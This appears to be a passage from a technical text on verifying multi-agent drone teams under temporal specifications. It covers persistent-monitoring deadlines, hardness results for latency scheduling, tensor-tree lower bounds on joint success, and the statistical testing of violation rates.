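Two simulated agents had to occupy each of four zones for 30 per cent of the time. These shares add up to 1.2, which is too much for one agent. The agents trained for 150,000 episodes and then ran for 200,000 steps. They met all four shares in the long run, although they were within communication range only 30 per cent of the time. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a connected network and requires the shares to add up to at most $N-1$ for $N$ agents, which is 1 here. The test did not involve any other reward.

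As with a single agent, requiring that each zone be occupied for a share of the time does not guarantee a visit by any deadline. In the experiment, the multipliers changed only every 1,000 steps. For fixed multipliers, one optimal response is to station the two agents in the two most neglected zones, which leaves the other two empty until the next update.

### Whether any schedule meets the deadlines

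A team may keep missing its deadlines because it learned badly or because the deadlines are impossible. Research on persistent monitoring addresses the second possibility by looking for the schedule with the lowest worst-case latency, where latency is the time since the last visit to a site. In calm air, a team can meet a deadline of $k$ at every site if that lowest value is at most $k$. When deadlines differ, sites with shorter deadlines get larger weights, so a site with a five-step deadline counts twice as much as one with a ten-step deadline.

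*Minimizing Worst-Case Weighted Latency for Multi-Robot Persistent Monitoring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about how hard the problem is. For one robot and equal weights, the best schedule is the shortest tour of all sites, so finding it is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. With unequal weights the problem is APX-hard, meaning that even getting within some fixed factor of the optimum is NP-hard. Other researchers have studied the reverse question of how few robots can meet a given set of latency limits.

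An engineer can still use a simple test to show that some teams meet their deadlines. If $n$ robots space themselves evenly along a tour of length $\ell$, every site gets a visit each $\ell/n$ time units, so four drones on a 40-step tour meet a ten-step deadline. A team that fails this test may still meet the deadline with a different arrangement. In an example from Wang and colleagues, three sites form a triangle with sides of length 1, and a fourth lies 5 away from one of them. Three robots evenly spaced on the shortest tour, which has length 13, give a latency of 4.33. If one robot stays at the remote site and the other two circle the triangle, the latency is 1.5.

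Cyclic schedules divide the sites into groups and space one or more robots evenly along a tour of each group. With equal weights, the best cyclic schedule for $n$ robots has at most $2(1-1/n)$ times the optimal latency. If the best cyclic schedule for four robots has a latency of 15, the optimum is at least 10. The robots can then meet any deadline of 15 or more and none below 10, but the bound doesn't determine whether they can meet deadlines in between. For two robots the factor is 1, so the best cyclic schedule is optimal.

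It would help to know that a team can always use a periodic schedule, one that repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that periodic schedules can come arbitrarily close to the optimal latency, but not that one can reach it. This leaves the question open only when the deadline equals the optimal latency. Even then, a periodic schedule is enough if time is discrete and nothing is random. There are then finitely many live product states, so a team that meets its deadlines forever must return to an earlier state, and it can repeat the steps it took in between.

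Whether the team meets a deadline also depends on where the robots start. If all three robots in the triangle example start together at the site nearest to the remote one, they need at least 5 time units to reach the remote site, so they miss a deadline of 2 once before settling into a latency of 1.5. Wang and colleagues show that a team can achieve the optimal long-run latency from any starting position after a limited delay. But a monitor with a permanent failure state would reject every run that misses the deadline during that delay, so the engineer should either start the robots in suitable places or have the specification take effect later.

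Wang and colleagues also train schedules with reinforcement learning. They add the largest latency so far to the state so that an ordinary average-cost method can minimise the worst case. A learned schedule that meets the deadlines proves that they are possible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are impossible. Solving the safety game behind a shield determines whether the deadlines can be met, and the game can include wind, but the solver has to examine every product state.

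### Bounding the team's success without the joint state space

Once the policies are fixed, the engineer wants to know the whole team's probability of success. If duties are fixed and the drones are independent, this is the product of the drones' individual probabilities, so two drones that each succeed with probability 0.955 both succeed with probability 0.912. Multiplication is not enough when the specification links the agents, for example when one drone may enter its zone only after another has reached its own. The usual calculation then needs a value for every joint state, which means $10^{24}$ values for eight agents with 1,000 states each.

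*Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* avoids this table by following the routes through the monitor that end in success. Along each route, every agent must meet certain conditions at each step, such as being outside a zone at one step and inside it at the next. If the agents move independently, the probability that they all do so is a product with one factor per agent. The program therefore stores one list of factors for each agent, or 8,000 numbers per route in the example, and adds up the routes' probabilities. It builds the routes as a tree, working backwards from success, and can delete those that add little to the total. Deleting a route can only lower the total, so the result is still a lower bound.

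The transition probabilities can lie anywhere within stated limits. The program uses the least favourable values for each route separately, which makes the bound cautious. Suppose a flight to A succeeds with probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and a drone that fails is certain to arrive on the next attempt. The drone reaches A with probability 1, but the program adds 0.8 for the route on which the first flight succeeds to 0.1 for the route on which it fails, and gives a bound of 0.9.

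In the main test, two drones had to reach their zones in a set order within 30 steps. Each drone's two coordinates counted as separate agents, so the model had four agents. The certified value in the table is an average over starting positions, and the last column comes from 2,000 simulated runs.

| Method | Joint cells | Memory | Time | Certified success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
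| Tensor tree, coarse grid | 41 million | 2.2 MB | 3.3 s | 0.146 | 47% |
| Tensor tree, fine grid | 170 billion | 87 MB | 130 s | 0.414 | 45% |
| Earlier tree method, fine grid | 170 billion | 45 MB | 4.3 s | 0.072 | 44% |
| Method using joint states | 160,000 | 17 GB | 47 hours | 0.027 | 56% |

The finer grid hardly changed how well the drones flew, but it nearly tripled the certified value. The method using joint states produced the most successful controller and the weakest certificate, so a low certified value may reflect the calculation more than the controller. On a smaller parking task, where joint states were still manageable, a joint-state method certified 0.82 and the tensor tree at most 0.65. One reason is that each agent in the tree method reacts only to its own state and the monitor's. Each agent must still know the monitor's state, which depends on what the others have done.

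This method handles recurring deadlines poorly. The number of routes can grow exponentially with mission length when the monitor can return to earlier states, as a deadline counter does at every visit. For one site, a ten-step deadline and 100 steps, about $10^{30}$ patterns of visits satisfy the requirement. Deleting most of them would leave a very low bound. Fixed duties suit deadlines better because the engineer can check each drone's counter separately.

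### Testing the team

The alternative is to fly the mission many times and count violations. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent episodes is $(1-p)^{500}$, which is 5 per cent when $p$ is 0.6 per cent. So 500 episodes without a violation show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.6 per cent. Showing that it is below 5 per cent takes 59 such episodes, and below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

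A test can still certify a team that commits a few violations. The team with slack 2 violates its specification on 2 per cent of missions, so an engineer would expect about ten violations in 500 missions. From ten violations, the engineer could conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3.4 per cent, well under the 10 per cent that a requirement of 0.9 allows.

The engineer has to choose the policies before running the test. A team with a violation rate of 0.6 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 500-episode test by luck. If an engineer tests 20 such teams and keeps any that pass, there is a 64 per cent chance of keeping at least one. The result also no longer applies after further training.

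Testing needs no division of risk and no independence between the drones, because it observes the team as a whole. The checks differ in what they take for granted:

| Check | About the model | About the labels | About deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bound for each agent, with the risks added | Each agent's bounds hold whatever the others do | They match what really happened | Transition probabilities stay within the bounds |
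| Tensor tree | The same, and the agents move independently | The same, and each proposition concerns one agent | The same |
| Test missions | Nothing, if the tests are real flights | They match what really happened | Conditions are like those of the tests |

Wrong labels can cause errors in all three. Suppose a sensor is faulty and one in 100 recorded visits to A or B never happened. With slack 2, the drone turns back and returns eight steps later, so the real gap is at least 16 steps. The log would show the team succeeding on 98 per cent of missions when the true figure was about 80 per cent. To detect this, the test needs a separate record of the visits, such as one from a camera at each site.

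If the wind strengthens until one flight in five fails, the team with slack 2 succeeds on only 85 per cent of missions, far below the rate that tests in the weaker wind would have shown. A bound that assumed only that flights succeed at least 80 per cent of the time would have given 85 per cent from the start, and would still be correct.

Gusts that last for several steps reverse the comparison. Suppose one deadline in ten falls in a gust that makes all three of the drone's attempts fail. Slack 2 is then no better than slack 0, and the team succeeds on about 12 per cent of missions. The calculated bound would remain at 85 per cent, because its calculation is based on independent attempts. Test flights in such weather would probably reveal the problem on the first mission.
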